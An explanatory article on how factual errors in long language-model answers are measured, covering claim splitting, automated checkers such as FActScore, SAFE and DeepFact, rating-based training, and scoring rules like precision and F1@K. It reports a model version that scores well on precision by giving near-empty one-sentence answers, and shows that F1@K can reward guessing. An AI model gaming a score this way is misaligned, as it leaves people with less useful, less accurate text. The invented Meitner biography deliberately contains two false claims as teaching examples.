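# Factual errors in long AI answers and why evaluators miss them

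## What a long answer contains and how it is rated

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text to write text of its own. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Ask it for a biography or a description of a disease and it will often return several paragraphs, with dozens of statements of fact in them, most of them true and perhaps a few false. Companies judge such answers in order to compare and train their models, and users judge them whenever they decide whether to rely on what they have read. The following answer is invented, but a model might well give something like it to a person who asks who Lise Meitner was:

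> Lise Meitner (1878–1968) was an Austrian and Swedish physicist who helped discover nuclear fission. Born in Vienna, she earned her doctorate at the University of Vienna in 1906 and then moved to Berlin, where she worked with the chemist Otto Hahn and helped discover the element protactinium. She became the first woman in Germany to hold a full professorship in physics. In July 1936 she fled to the Netherlands, and she later settled in Stockholm. In 1938 Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that uranium bombarded with neutrons forms barium, and that December Meitner worked out the physics with her cousin, Otto Robert Frisch. Hahn alone received the 1944 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Element 109, meitnerium, is named after her.

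The answer reads well and is nearly all correct, but two details are wrong. In fact, Meitner fled in July 1938, and Frisch was her nephew. Neither error contradicts anything else in the text, so a reader would need an outside source or prior knowledge of Meitner's life to catch them.

"Right" and "wrong" are poor labels for an answer like this, and a more exact description has to refer to its parts. A claim is one statement of fact that someone can check separately. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for scoring the accuracy of long texts, calls this an atomic fact and defines it as a short sentence containing one piece of information. For example, "Meitner was born in Vienna" is one claim, and "Meitner took her doctorate in 1906" is another. The answer above contains about 25 claims, depending on how finely one divides it.

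Whole sentences are too coarse a unit for rating accuracy. The one about Meitner's flight contains three claims: she fled to the Netherlands (true), she did so in July 1936 (false), and she later settled in Stockholm (true). A rater who marks the whole sentence must either reject two true claims or accept the wrong date. Some statements are not factual claims. For example, if the answer had called Meitner the most admirable physicist of her generation, no reference work could have confirmed or refuted it.

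### A verdict on each claim

An evaluator can judge the answer by looking up each claim and recording whether it is correct. For the Meitner biography, this gives 23 correct claims and two false ones, and an editor with the list knows exactly what to fix. This method requires 25 separate checks for a text that takes under a minute to read.

The verdicts "false" and "unsupported" are easy to confuse. A claim is false if good evidence contradicts it, and unsupported if the checker has found no evidence good enough to confirm it. An unsupported claim may still be true. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *AgenticFinBench*, a set of test tasks for AI systems that do financial research. They call a claim refuted only when the evidence explicitly conflicts with it, and unverified when the evidence is insufficient.

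Suppose the answer had added that Meitner, at the age of eight, kept a notebook of her research under her pillow. This is true, and a full biography will confirm it, but a checker who has only a one-page encyclopedia entry won't find it there and should mark the claim "unsupported". To allow for this, Min and colleagues pick a source that readers would trust and judge whether it supports the claim, rather than whether the claim is true in some absolute sense. The number of "unsupported" claims therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the source the checker uses.

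For systems that search the web before they answer, "support" can also mean that the system retrieved evidence for what it wrote. *AgenticFinBench* calls such a claim grounded. A grounded claim can still be false, since the system may have copied a mistake from a web page, and a system can also write a true claim without having retrieved evidence for it.

Checking an answer's claims does not reveal what it omits unless somebody has first decided what it should contain. The answer mentions that Meitner fled, but not that she did so because she came from a Jewish family and Germany was under Nazi rule. If the date were corrected, every claim in the sentence about her flight would be true, but the reader would still miss the main point. Checking claims can even give better scores to answers that leave more out. If the biography were cut to its opening sentence, both errors would disappear, along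 with most of the information. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model that writes fewer facts may score higher on their measure, even if nobody wants the shorter text.

### How often an answer contains at least one error

Once every claim has a verdict, evaluators can count errors in two ways. The first is the share of all claims that are false, which shows how dense the errors are. The second is the response-level error rate, the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, includes a measure of the second type, called the "response-level hallucination rate" ("hallucination" is the common word for a false statement that a model presents as fact).

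The two can be very far apart. Suppose that each claim is false with probability e, independently of all the others. A single claim is then true with probability 1 − e, and all n claims in an answer are true with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance that at least one is false is what remains:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

| Share of claims that are false | 5 claims | 25 claims | 50 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
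| 0.5% | 2% | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 2% | 10% | 40% | 64% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 72% | 92% | 99% |

A model that gets 98% of its claims right is reliable when an answer contains five claims, since nine in ten such answers have no errors. At fifty claims, nearly two in three answers contain at least one error. To reduce that to one answer in ten, the model would have to be wrong on only about one claim in 475. A response-level error rate therefore means little unless one knows how many claims the answers contain. A model that gives short answers can have a lower response-level error rate than one that gives longer answers but makes fewer mistakes per claim.

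Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because they can share a cause. For example, a model that has mixed up two people of the same name will probably get the birthplace, the education and the career wrong together. Claims also differ in difficulty, which a single value of e doesn't reflect. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) does the same kind of calculation for sets of ten linked questions, all of which a model must get right, and warns that correlated errors make the result an approximation.

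Suppose 100 answers contain 50 claims each and 2% of the claims are false, which makes 100 false claims in total. If the errors fall independently, about 64 of the answers contain at least one. If they are concentrated ten to an answer, only 10 answers are affected. If every answer has exactly one, all 100 are affected. The average is one error per answer in each case, but the share of answers with an error depends on how the errors are distributed, so the formula is best read as a rough guide to how quickly small error rates add up.

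### One rating for the whole answer

Most people who judge a long answer give it an overall rating rather than going through it claim by claim. An overall rating is either a single score for the whole answer or a choice between two answers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, describes the usual forms: a score from 1 to 5, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or two answers side by side with a scale for how strongly the rater prefers one. The rater can be a person or another language model.

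An overall rating is quick to give and covers things that a list of verdicts leaves out, such as whether the text is clear and answers the question. It can also reflect omissions, but it doesn't include the rater's reasons. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) object in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a single score obscures how the raters reached it and what they traded off.

Three people could each give the Meitner biography 4 out of 5 for different reasons, and a spreadsheet of ratings would not include those reasons. Anna checks nothing and takes off a point because she finds the prose a little dry. Ben knows that Frisch was Meitner's nephew and takes off a point for that mistake, but he misses the wrong date. Carla notices both mistakes but considers them minor, and she takes off a point because the answer never explains why Meitner fled.

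Any such score depends on three separate things, which arguments about AI accuracy often confuse: how many errors the answer contains, how many of them the evaluator finds, and how much each error found lowers the rating. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that an evaluator finds. Here it is zero for Anna, 50% for Ben and 100% for Carla. The errors still didn't affect Carla's score, because she deducted nothing for them.

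If every found error costs the same, the total deduction is a simple product:

deduction = errors present × detection rate × points lost per error found

Suppose each error a rater finds lowers the rating by half a point. An answer with four errors loses half a point if the rater finds only one of them, and so does an answer with a single error that the rater finds. Someone who sees only the ratings cannot tell these answers apart. The remedy depends on the problem. If answers contain too many errors, the model needs to be better. If raters miss errors, they may need more time or better sources. If they find errors but give them little weight, the rating instructions may need to change.

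A detection rate is also harder to obtain than a rating, because someone must already know where the errors are, either from a slower, more thorough check or from having planted them. The rate is incomplete without a count of false alarms, since an evaluator who calls every claim false will find all the errors.

### How ratings become a training signal

Companies also use overall ratings to train models, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides this procedure into three parts.

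First, a rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The chosen answer may still contain errors, since it only has to be better than the other one. Some raters also record how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

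Next, developers train a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict those choices. It gives every answer a number, r, and a standard formula turns the numbers for answers A and B into a prediction:

probability that raters prefer A = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

(Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error probability above.) If the two numbers are equal, the predicted chance that raters choose A is 50%. If A's number is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with Lambert's book notes that honesty, tone, format and length are all combined in the one number each answer gets.

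Finally, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so no person has to read them. The training program changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps it from becoming too different from the original model.

Ratings can also come from ordinary users. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down as an additional reward signal. Some training doesn't rely on human opinion. In mathematics, for example, a program can often compare the result with a known solution, but a biography has no such answer key.

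Suppose raters compare the Meitner answer with a copy that differs only in having the correct date, July 1938. If no rater notices the difference, they will prefer each version about half the time. The reward model then has no basis for scoring the two differently, so training does not penalize the language model for the false date.

Suppose instead that a share d of the raters notices the error and always picks the correct version, while the rest choose at random. The correct version then wins with probability (1 + d)/2, and the formula above gives a gap between the two rewards of ln((1 + d)/(1 − d)). With d at 10%, the correct version wins 55% of the comparisons and the gap is 0.2. With d at 90%, it wins 95% and the gap is 2.9. The gap is larger only because more raters noticed the error, since the date is equally false in both cases.

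Pairs of answers in real training data rarely differ in only one detail. The answer with the wrong date may also be better organised or explain fission more clearly, and a rater who misses the error will reasonably prefer it. That preference is then recorded for the whole answer, including the incorrect "July 1936".

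## Splitting an answer into claims and checking each one

A rater who gives one score to a whole answer can overlook a detail such as "July 1936", but a checker who must judge every claim has to at least look it up. Since 2023, researchers have built a series of programs that check long answers this way, using language models for most of the steps. Each new program corrects faults in earlier ones, and those faults limit how far anyone can trust a verdict of "supported" or "unsupported".

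### From a sentence to a verdict

The programs differ in detail, but most of them follow the same steps:

1. Split the answer into sentences.
2. Extract the claims from each sentence (decomposition).
3. Rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text (decontextualisation).
4. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice.
5. Retrieve evidence for each remaining claim, either from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search.
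6. Compare the claim with the evidence and give a verdict.

Suppose a program receives the sentence about fission from the Meitner biography, followed by an added word of praise:

> In 1938 Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that uranium bombarded with neutrons forms barium. That December, Meitner worked out the physics with her cousin, Otto Robert Frisch. It was one of the most beautiful insights in the history of science.

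| Claim as extracted | Claim rewritten to stand alone | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hahn and Strassmann showed that uranium bombarded with neutrons forms barium. | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that uranium bombarded with neutrons forms barium. | Supported |
| They showed this in 1938. | Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in 1938 that uranium bombarded with neutrons forms barium. | Supported |
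| That December Meitner worked out the physics. | In December 1938 Lise Meitner worked out the physics of how uranium bombarded with neutrons forms barium. | Supported |
| She did so with Frisch. | Lise Meitner worked out the physics of how uranium bombarded with neutrons forms barium with Otto Robert Frisch. | Supported |
| Frisch was her cousin. | Otto Robert Frisch was Lise Meitner's cousin. | False |
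| It was one of the most beautiful insights in the history of science. | (none) | Dropped as an opinion |

Without the rewriting, the program would search for "that December" with no year and "the physics" with no subject. The claim about Frisch fails the check because any full biography calls him Meitner's nephew.

Many programs don't separate false claims from unsupported ones. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) explains its decision to merge them with a study in which annotators compared 320 claims with the search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. An "unsupported" label from such a program therefore usually means that evidence is missing, and someone still has to check whether the claim is wrong.

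The quality of the extracted claims matters as much as the search. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements. Each claim should be checkable, follow from the original sentence, make sense alone and be a size the verifier handles well, and together the claims should cover every checkable statement in the sentence. These requirements conflict. A short claim is easy to check but may lack a date or condition it needs, and adding that context gives the claim more details that could fail the check.

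### From one Wikipedia page to the open web

FActScore originally relied mostly on people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, proposed a list of claims for each biography, and annotators corrected the list, splitting some claims further and merging others. A second group looked up every claim in English Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography.

One sentence in the data stated that the performer Ylona Garcia had appeared in three named television shows. It was split into eight claims. Wikipedia supported four of them, including her appearance in *ASAP*, but not the two claims that she appeared in the other shows. The remaining two claims were that these other shows are television shows. The annotators marked them "irrelevant" because they belong in the biography only if Garcia appeared in the shows.

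Min and colleagues then automated the checking. Their program retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and gives them to a language model, along with the claim and the question "True or False?". When ChatGPT checked claims from its own biographies without any passages, it labeled 90% of them as supported, while human annotators had labeled 58% as supported. With the passages, ChatGPT's figure fell to 65%. Even with passages, a verifier can accept a claim because it sounds likely. One version accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect.

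The best automated estimate for those biographies was 58.7%, almost exactly the human figure. It came from a smaller model combined with a statistical test of each claim's wording. But this combination was worse than ChatGPT at identifying unsupported claims. It scored 70.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed errors and false alarms, while ChatGPT scored 80.2. The smaller model wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, and these mistakes cancelled out in the average, whereas ChatGPT mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims. So a program can estimate a model's overall accuracy well and still be poor at finding the sentences that need correcting.

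Relying on one Wikipedia page can make FActScore reject true claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which correctly says that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. FActScore rejects the claim because Flaherty's page doesn't include it. FActScore also checks each claim without first making it stand alone, so the verifier cannot identify the film in an extracted claim such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford".

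*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) addresses both problems with a program called SAFE. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, asks a model whether the claim is relevant to the question, and then runs up to five Google searches for it. SAFE judges the claim from search snippets, the short extracts shown under each link, without opening the pages.

### Claims that nobody can check

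FActScore was tested on biographies, which consist almost entirely of facts. Other answers mix facts with advice, opinions, examples and figures of speech, and SAFE, which uses FActScore's extraction instructions, turns all of it into claims. Song and colleagues found that these claims included "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". No search can confirm the first, so it counts against the answer, while the second improves the score even though it is trivially true.

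SAFE's relevance check should remove such material, but it also removes relevant claims. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction on five texts, it dropped 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the dropped claims were relevant. In one answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles, SAFE discarded the construction dates of an Italian castle that the answer had offered as an example.

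The program VeriScore extracts only checkable claims. It gives a language model one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, and prompts it to extract claims about events or states, including the times, places and other details needed to identify them. Because the model has the neighbouring sentences, it can replace "he" with a name, so VeriScore doesn't need SAFE's separate rewriting step. VeriScore finds about 2.3 claims per sentence when a model continues a passage from a non-fiction book, and almost none when it writes a short story.

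Three annotators compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The test somewhat favoured VeriScore because Song and colleagues told annotators to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce, and left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The result shows that VeriScore extracts cleaner lists, but not that its verdicts are more accurate.

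### Conditions and connections that get lost

A claim can be checkable and still misrepresent the answer it came from. One AI answer about gold included the statement that the price could fall by 20–50% or more if people stopped wanting gold jewellery. SAFE extracted "The price of gold could drop by 20-50% or more" without the condition, so the verifier judged an unconditional prediction that the answer did not contain.

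In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often SAFE extracts incomplete claims. Four annotators checked 451 claims from answers to ordinary user questions and found that about 13% were incomplete. Half of these had lost a condition, more than a third contained an ambiguous name or term, and a few made a comparison without specifying what was being compared.

They then took a second set of answers, completed such claims by hand and checked them again. A quarter of the completed claims received a different verdict. Fewer were now supported and more were contradicted, so incomplete claims make answers look more accurate than they are. If both rates held for the same set of answers, about 3% of all extracted claims would have a wrong verdict solely because they were incomplete. That is as large as the error rates that evaluators often want to measure.

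Splitting can also remove an error altogether. Consider this sentence:

> Meitner fled Germany in July 1938 because she had helped discover protactinium.

Suppose an answer says that Lise Meitner fled Germany in July 1938 because she had helped discover protactinium. She did both things, but the discovery was not why she fled. A program that extracts only these two claims will mark both as supported and give the sentence a perfect score, since neither claim includes the false causal link.

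Song and colleagues describe an answer which stated that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker can confirm that he won and that he has this reputation without learning whether the win led to the reputation. Song and colleagues find it hard to say whether such a sentence contains one claim or several, and they note that long claims are harder to verify and likely to be judged inconclusive.

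VeriFact, Liu and colleagues' program, adds the missing connection as a separate claim. It starts with SAFE's claims and compares them with the original text to find words that no claim covers. Three language models then check for incomplete claims and for missing connections of time, cause or condition. If any of them detects a problem, a model completes the claim or writes a new one that states the connection. In the Meitner example, the new claim would be that she fled because she had helped discover protactinium, and a biography would refute it.

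Liu and colleagues tested the repairs on answers they chose because SAFE had done badly on them. The share of incomplete claims fell from 57% to 23%, but the number of missing connections fell only from 1.2 to 0.8 per answer, so most were still missing after several additional passes by large models. Someone who relies on a list of claims should also check the answer itself for words that mark connections, such as "because", "therefore" and "after".

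### Does SAFE outperform human annotators?

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with those of FActScore's human annotators and concluded that the program did better. The usually quoted result is that SAFE agreed with the annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims and was right in most of a sample of 100 disagreements. The comparison covered only biographies.

The comparison was also unequal, because SAFE could search the whole web while the annotators had to judge by English Wikipedia. An annotator who correctly reported that Wikipedia didn't support a claim would seem to be wrong if SAFE found support elsewhere. Min and colleagues had searched the wider web for 30 unsupported claims from ChatGPT's biographies of little-known people and found that three were true. One was the title of a memoir, which Google Books listed but Wikipedia didn't. The restriction explains some of the disagreements,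 though a sample of 30 is too small to show how many.

A fairer comparison needs annotators who can use the web too. Zhao and colleagues trained three university students for 40 minutes, gave them full internet access, and had each check the same 786 claims from 18 biographies. The researchers treated the majority verdict as correct and compared it with the verdicts of three programs, including their own, BAFE.

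| Program | Agreement with the majority verdict | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

BAFE first compares each claim with a Wikipedia page, as FActScore does. If the page doesn't support the claim, BAFE rewrites the claim to stand alone and runs a single Google search. Most claims pass at the first stage, which makes BAFE faster and cheaper than SAFE.

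Using fewer searches also did not reduce accuracy in this test. SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations, after its repeated searches kept returning the same line from a film website, "75 wins & 50 nominations", which covers all awards. BAFE's single search also returned the Wikipedia entry, which lists four Oscar nominations.

SAFE agreed with the students less often than they agreed with each other. All three students agreed on 685 of the 786 claims and split two to one on the other 101, so on average any two students agreed on about 91% of all claims. SAFE agreed with the majority on 84.5%, even though agreeing with a majority is usually easier than agreeing with one other person. These data give no reason to think that SAFE judges claims better than people with the same access to the web, but it costs far less than the $4 per answer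 that Min and colleagues paid.

FActScore agreed with the students 70% of the time, less often than a program that answered "supported" every time would have. Zhao and colleagues report a Fleiss κ (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.77, which implies that about three quarters of the students' verdicts were "supported". However, all of these results come from only 18 answers, and claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together, so the percentages could shift in a larger sample.

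### How finely to split

Programs can also split an answer into too many claims. Song and colleagues cite a text about Longwood House, Napoleon's home in exile. SAFE extracted four claims from it: that the house is a place, that it is a museum about Napoleon, that it is among the best of these museums, and that it is among the best of them worldwide. The first claim adds almost nothing. The other three repeat one another, so if Longwood House were not a museum, a single mistake would count as three.

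Extra claims cause even more trouble when a program judges whole sentences, because a sentence usually counts as supported only if every claim in it does. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of true claims would reject 14% of true sentences split into three claims and 43% of those split into eleven. Magomere and colleagues observed a difference of this kind on biographies written by ChatGPT. With the same small model doing the splitting, FActScore's instructions produced 11 claims per sentence and VeriScore's produced about three. Verdicts based on VeriScore's claims had an F1 of 83, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences, compared with 74 for FActScore's.

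Too little splitting didn't work well either. Across all of Magomere and colleagues' tests, a method that produced fewer than two claims per input scored about 66, much the same as FActScore's instructions. They trained a small model to split text to suit their verifier, and it scored 72 with an average of eight claims per input. The best claim size therefore depends partly on the verifier.

Splitting an answer into claims also helps when no one looks up evidence. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared methods that ask a model the same question several times and treat a statement as doubtful if the other answers don't support it. These methods generally worked better on single claims than on whole sentences. But they measure consistency, so they can miss a mistake that the model repeats every time.

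Two programs from 2026 are designed to keep a claim's context while still checking its details separately. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that, as of 2026, France has 64.5 million inhabitants, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year would make the whole claim fail. TriQua extracts a core statement, "France has population of 64.5 million", and attaches the year and the exclusion to it as separate details. The verifier receives all three parts together but can mark only the year as wrong, in which case the other two still count as correct.

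On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores differed from the human annotators' scores by 8.2 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by 9.0. Part of this modest gain may come from the comparison itself, because the human scores were based on short claims in the style of FActScore, and TriQua counts in similarly small units. TriQua's practical advantage is that it shows anyone correcting an answer which detail is wrong.

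*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences wherever it can. It keeps each checkable sentence whole and lists the pairs of people, places, dates and other items that the sentence connects. If the connections form one compact network, it checks the sentence in a single step. If the network is spread out or falls into separate parts, it checks each connection. When the evidence on part of a sentence is inconclusive, it builds a new claim from that part and searches again.

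ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences per answer, while VeriScore checked 34 claims and SAFE checked 94. On a shared set of sentences, ElementCheck was about as accurate as VeriScore at separating supported sentences from unsupported ones, and better at telling a contradiction from a lack of evidence.

Searching more than once helps the program find many more unsupported sentences. When Wang and colleagues had it judge every whole sentence after one search, it recognised only 16% of the unsupported ones. With further searches for unresolved parts, it recognised 52%, but it also rejected a few more true sentences.

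### Reports that need expert knowledge

Biographies suit these programs because a search can often find the relevant fact in a single line. But AI systems now also write research reports that draw on dozens of scientific papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeepFact-Bench, a test built from such reports. Its main part contains 621 claims in fields such as public health and environmental engineering, including 120 planted errors. Each claim is a full sentence, which counts as unsupported if any part of it is unsupported.

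The study compared older claim checkers with its own program, DeepFact-Eval, which works more like a researcher. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand the claim, runs a varied set of searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then uses each document to answer specific questions about details the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again, then gives a verdict with reasons.

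The table also includes FactCheck-GPT and FIRE, two other checkers of the older type, and GPT-Researcher, a general research program that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking. "Precision" is the share of accepted claims that were in fact supported, and "recall" is the share of supported claims that the program accepted.

| Program | Language model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
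|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | negligible |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | negligible |
| FIRE | GPT-4.1 | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
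| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.9% | not reported |

About 60% of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would be right about 60% of the time. None of the four older checkers is that accurate.

Their accuracy is low mainly because they reject supported claims. In a set of 100 claims, 60 would be supported and 40 unsupported. At the rates in the table, SAFE would reject 32 of the unsupported claims but also 36 of the supported ones. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 would reject 31 of the unsupported claims and only 7 of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher would accept nearly every supported claim, but also about 30 of the 40 unsupported ones, because it counts any source on the same topic as sufficient support.

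Searching by snippet works when a web page states the claim in similar words. But a sentence in a research report may combine a method from one part of a paper with a result from another, or summarise several papers, so no short extract contains all of it. The older checkers often return "unsupported" when their search finds nothing suitable. Song and colleagues had already seen this with a claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore marked the claim as unsupported because no snippet mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, but the snippets didn't show whether the claim was false.

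Just giving a verifier more text doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Song and colleagues opened the full web pages behind 15 inconclusive claims, they confirmed only one more. Wang and colleagues found that adding passages from full pages made ElementCheck slightly less accurate, probably because much of the extra text was irrelevant. A larger search budget didn't help GPT-Researcher either. DeepFact-Eval asks targeted questions of each document, which is a more likely reason for its lead than the amount it reads.

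That lead may be somewhat exaggerated. Huang and colleagues had experts revise the labels in DeepFact-Bench over several rounds, and in two of those rounds the experts reviewed verdicts from DeepFact-Eval itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such revisions can bias a test toward the programs involved. On two existing sets of test claims that DeepFact-Eval had no part in labelling, its verdicts matched the labels 85% and 82% of the time. These figures rose to 95% and 93% after a review of only the mismatches, which could not reveal errors that the verdicts and labels shared.

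DeepFact-Eval's accuracy also depends on the language model it uses. It was 81.5% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. All of these models date from 2025, and the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 suggests that current models would do better.

Checking every claim this thoroughly is expensive. At $1.16 per claim, checking the 25 claims in the Meitner biography would cost $29, while BAFE checks a whole biography for about seven cents. Checking ten related claims at a time would reduce the $29 to about $5, but it lowers accuracy by seven percentage points.

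## Turning claim verdicts into a score for the whole answer

Someone who has 25 or 80 separate verdicts usually wants a single number, to compare two models or to decide whether an answer is fit to use. There are several ways to calculate that number, and they can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. In some, errors that the checker has found barely affect the result.

### Three scores for the same verdicts

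Suppose an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones. Factual precision is the supported share:

P = S / (S + N)

The all-or-nothing score is stricter. An answer passes if N is zero and fails otherwise, so the response-level error rate is the share of answers that fail. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a paper on small programs that detect hallucinations, includes a judging prompt with this rule. One unsupported claim makes the whole response "hallucinated". Omissions don't count against a response, and a response that correctly declines to answer passes.

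F1@K also takes into account how much the answer contains. Wei and colleagues introduced it together with SAFE, and Song and colleagues use it for VeriScore. The evaluator first chooses K, the number of supported claims that a complete answer should have. Recall is then

R = min(S/K, 1)

and the final score combines the two:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

This kind of average (the harmonic mean) stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an answer needs both to score well.

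In this example, K is 64 and two answers address the same question. Answer A has 20 claims, all true, and Answer B has 80, of which 16 are false.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 20 | 64 |
| False claims | 0 | 16 |
| Precision | 100% | 80% |
| All-or-nothing | pass | fail |
| Recall with K = 64 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| F1@64 | 0.48 | 0.89 |

Answer A does better on precision and on the all-or-nothing score, but Answer B does much better on F1@64, even though one in five of its claims is false.

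Precision is the chance that a claim picked at random from the answer is right, which is useful to a reader who wants to rely on a sentence or two. The all-or-nothing score suits text that people will use without further checks, such as a leaflet for patients. But it gives an answer with one wrong date the same score as an answer with 16 errors, and a flawless answer fails if the verifier wrongly rejects a single claim. F1@K is meant for comparing models on tasks where a short answer would be inadequate, such as an overview of a research field.

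Precision alone can make a nearly useless model look good. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of one small Llama model, each trained with a different method for improving accuracy. One version had learned to reply in a single short sentence. Its biographies contained 0.4 supported claims on average, yet it had the highest precision, 37% against 35% for the untrained model. Its F1@20 was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model.

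Even precision depends on decisions that are easy to overlook, such as how to score a reply with no checkable claims. On a second set of questions, many of that model's replies had none. Amatya and colleagues gave these replies a precision of zero, which put the model's average at 10%. Leaving them out would have raised it to 78%. The method of averaging also matters. Answers A and B have a mean precision of 90%, but only 84% of their 100 combined claims are true.

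### When guessing raises the score

F1@K is the score in which known errors can matter least. As long as S is no larger than K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (S + N + K)

If a model adds one more claim, which is true with probability q, the top of the fraction grows by 2q on average and the bottom grows by 1. The expected score therefore rises whenever q is greater than half the current score.

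Adding a guess to answer A raises its expected score if the guess has more than a 24% chance of being right, which is half the current score. If the model added 20 guesses and eight were right, F1@64 would rise from 0.48 to 0.54, while precision would fall from 100% to 70%. Guessing stops raising the score only when the answer has K supported claims, because recall cannot go above 1.

### Where K comes from

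The ranking of A and B depends on K. At K = 25 they tie at 0.89, and at any lower value A scores higher. A low K suits readers who want brief answers, but evaluators rarely set K by asking what readers want. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in all the answers they collected for a given type of question, so an answer's score depends partly on which other models are in the test.

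Amatya and colleagues rescored the same set of responses with values of K from different groups of models. The untrained model's biographies scored 0.44 at K = 5 and 0.33 at K = 29. The order of the models didn't change in this case, but the gaps between them did. In their main comparison, one method's small advantage was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, cites a larger drop in the original SAFE results, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 out of 100 at K = 64 and 66.4 at K = 178. In the same results, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5.

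*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported claims instead. Liu and colleagues object that using one K for every question overstates coverage on simple questions and understates it on complex ones. Recall based on K also counts claims without weighing their importance, so an answer with 64 true but minor details gets full recall even if it leaves out the main point.

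Liu and colleagues' alternative is FactRBench, a test set with a list of reference facts for each of 1,096 questions. Recall is the share of the list that an answer covers. For 447 questions from Reddit, the facts come from popular human answers. For the other 649, they come from the answers of four large models, after VeriFact removed the claims it couldn't confirm. An evaluator could use such a list to notice that the Meitner biography never explains why she fled, but only if one of the sources gave the reason. The models with the highest precision on FactRBench did not always have the highest recall.

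For a few tasks, the right K is obvious. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes one in which the model must include every claim on a given list and no others, so K is the length of the list.

### A wrong dosage and a wrong middle name

Suppose an answer about a medicine has 20 claims and one is false. Precision is 95% whether the false claim is the dosage or the middle name of the chemist who discovered the drug.

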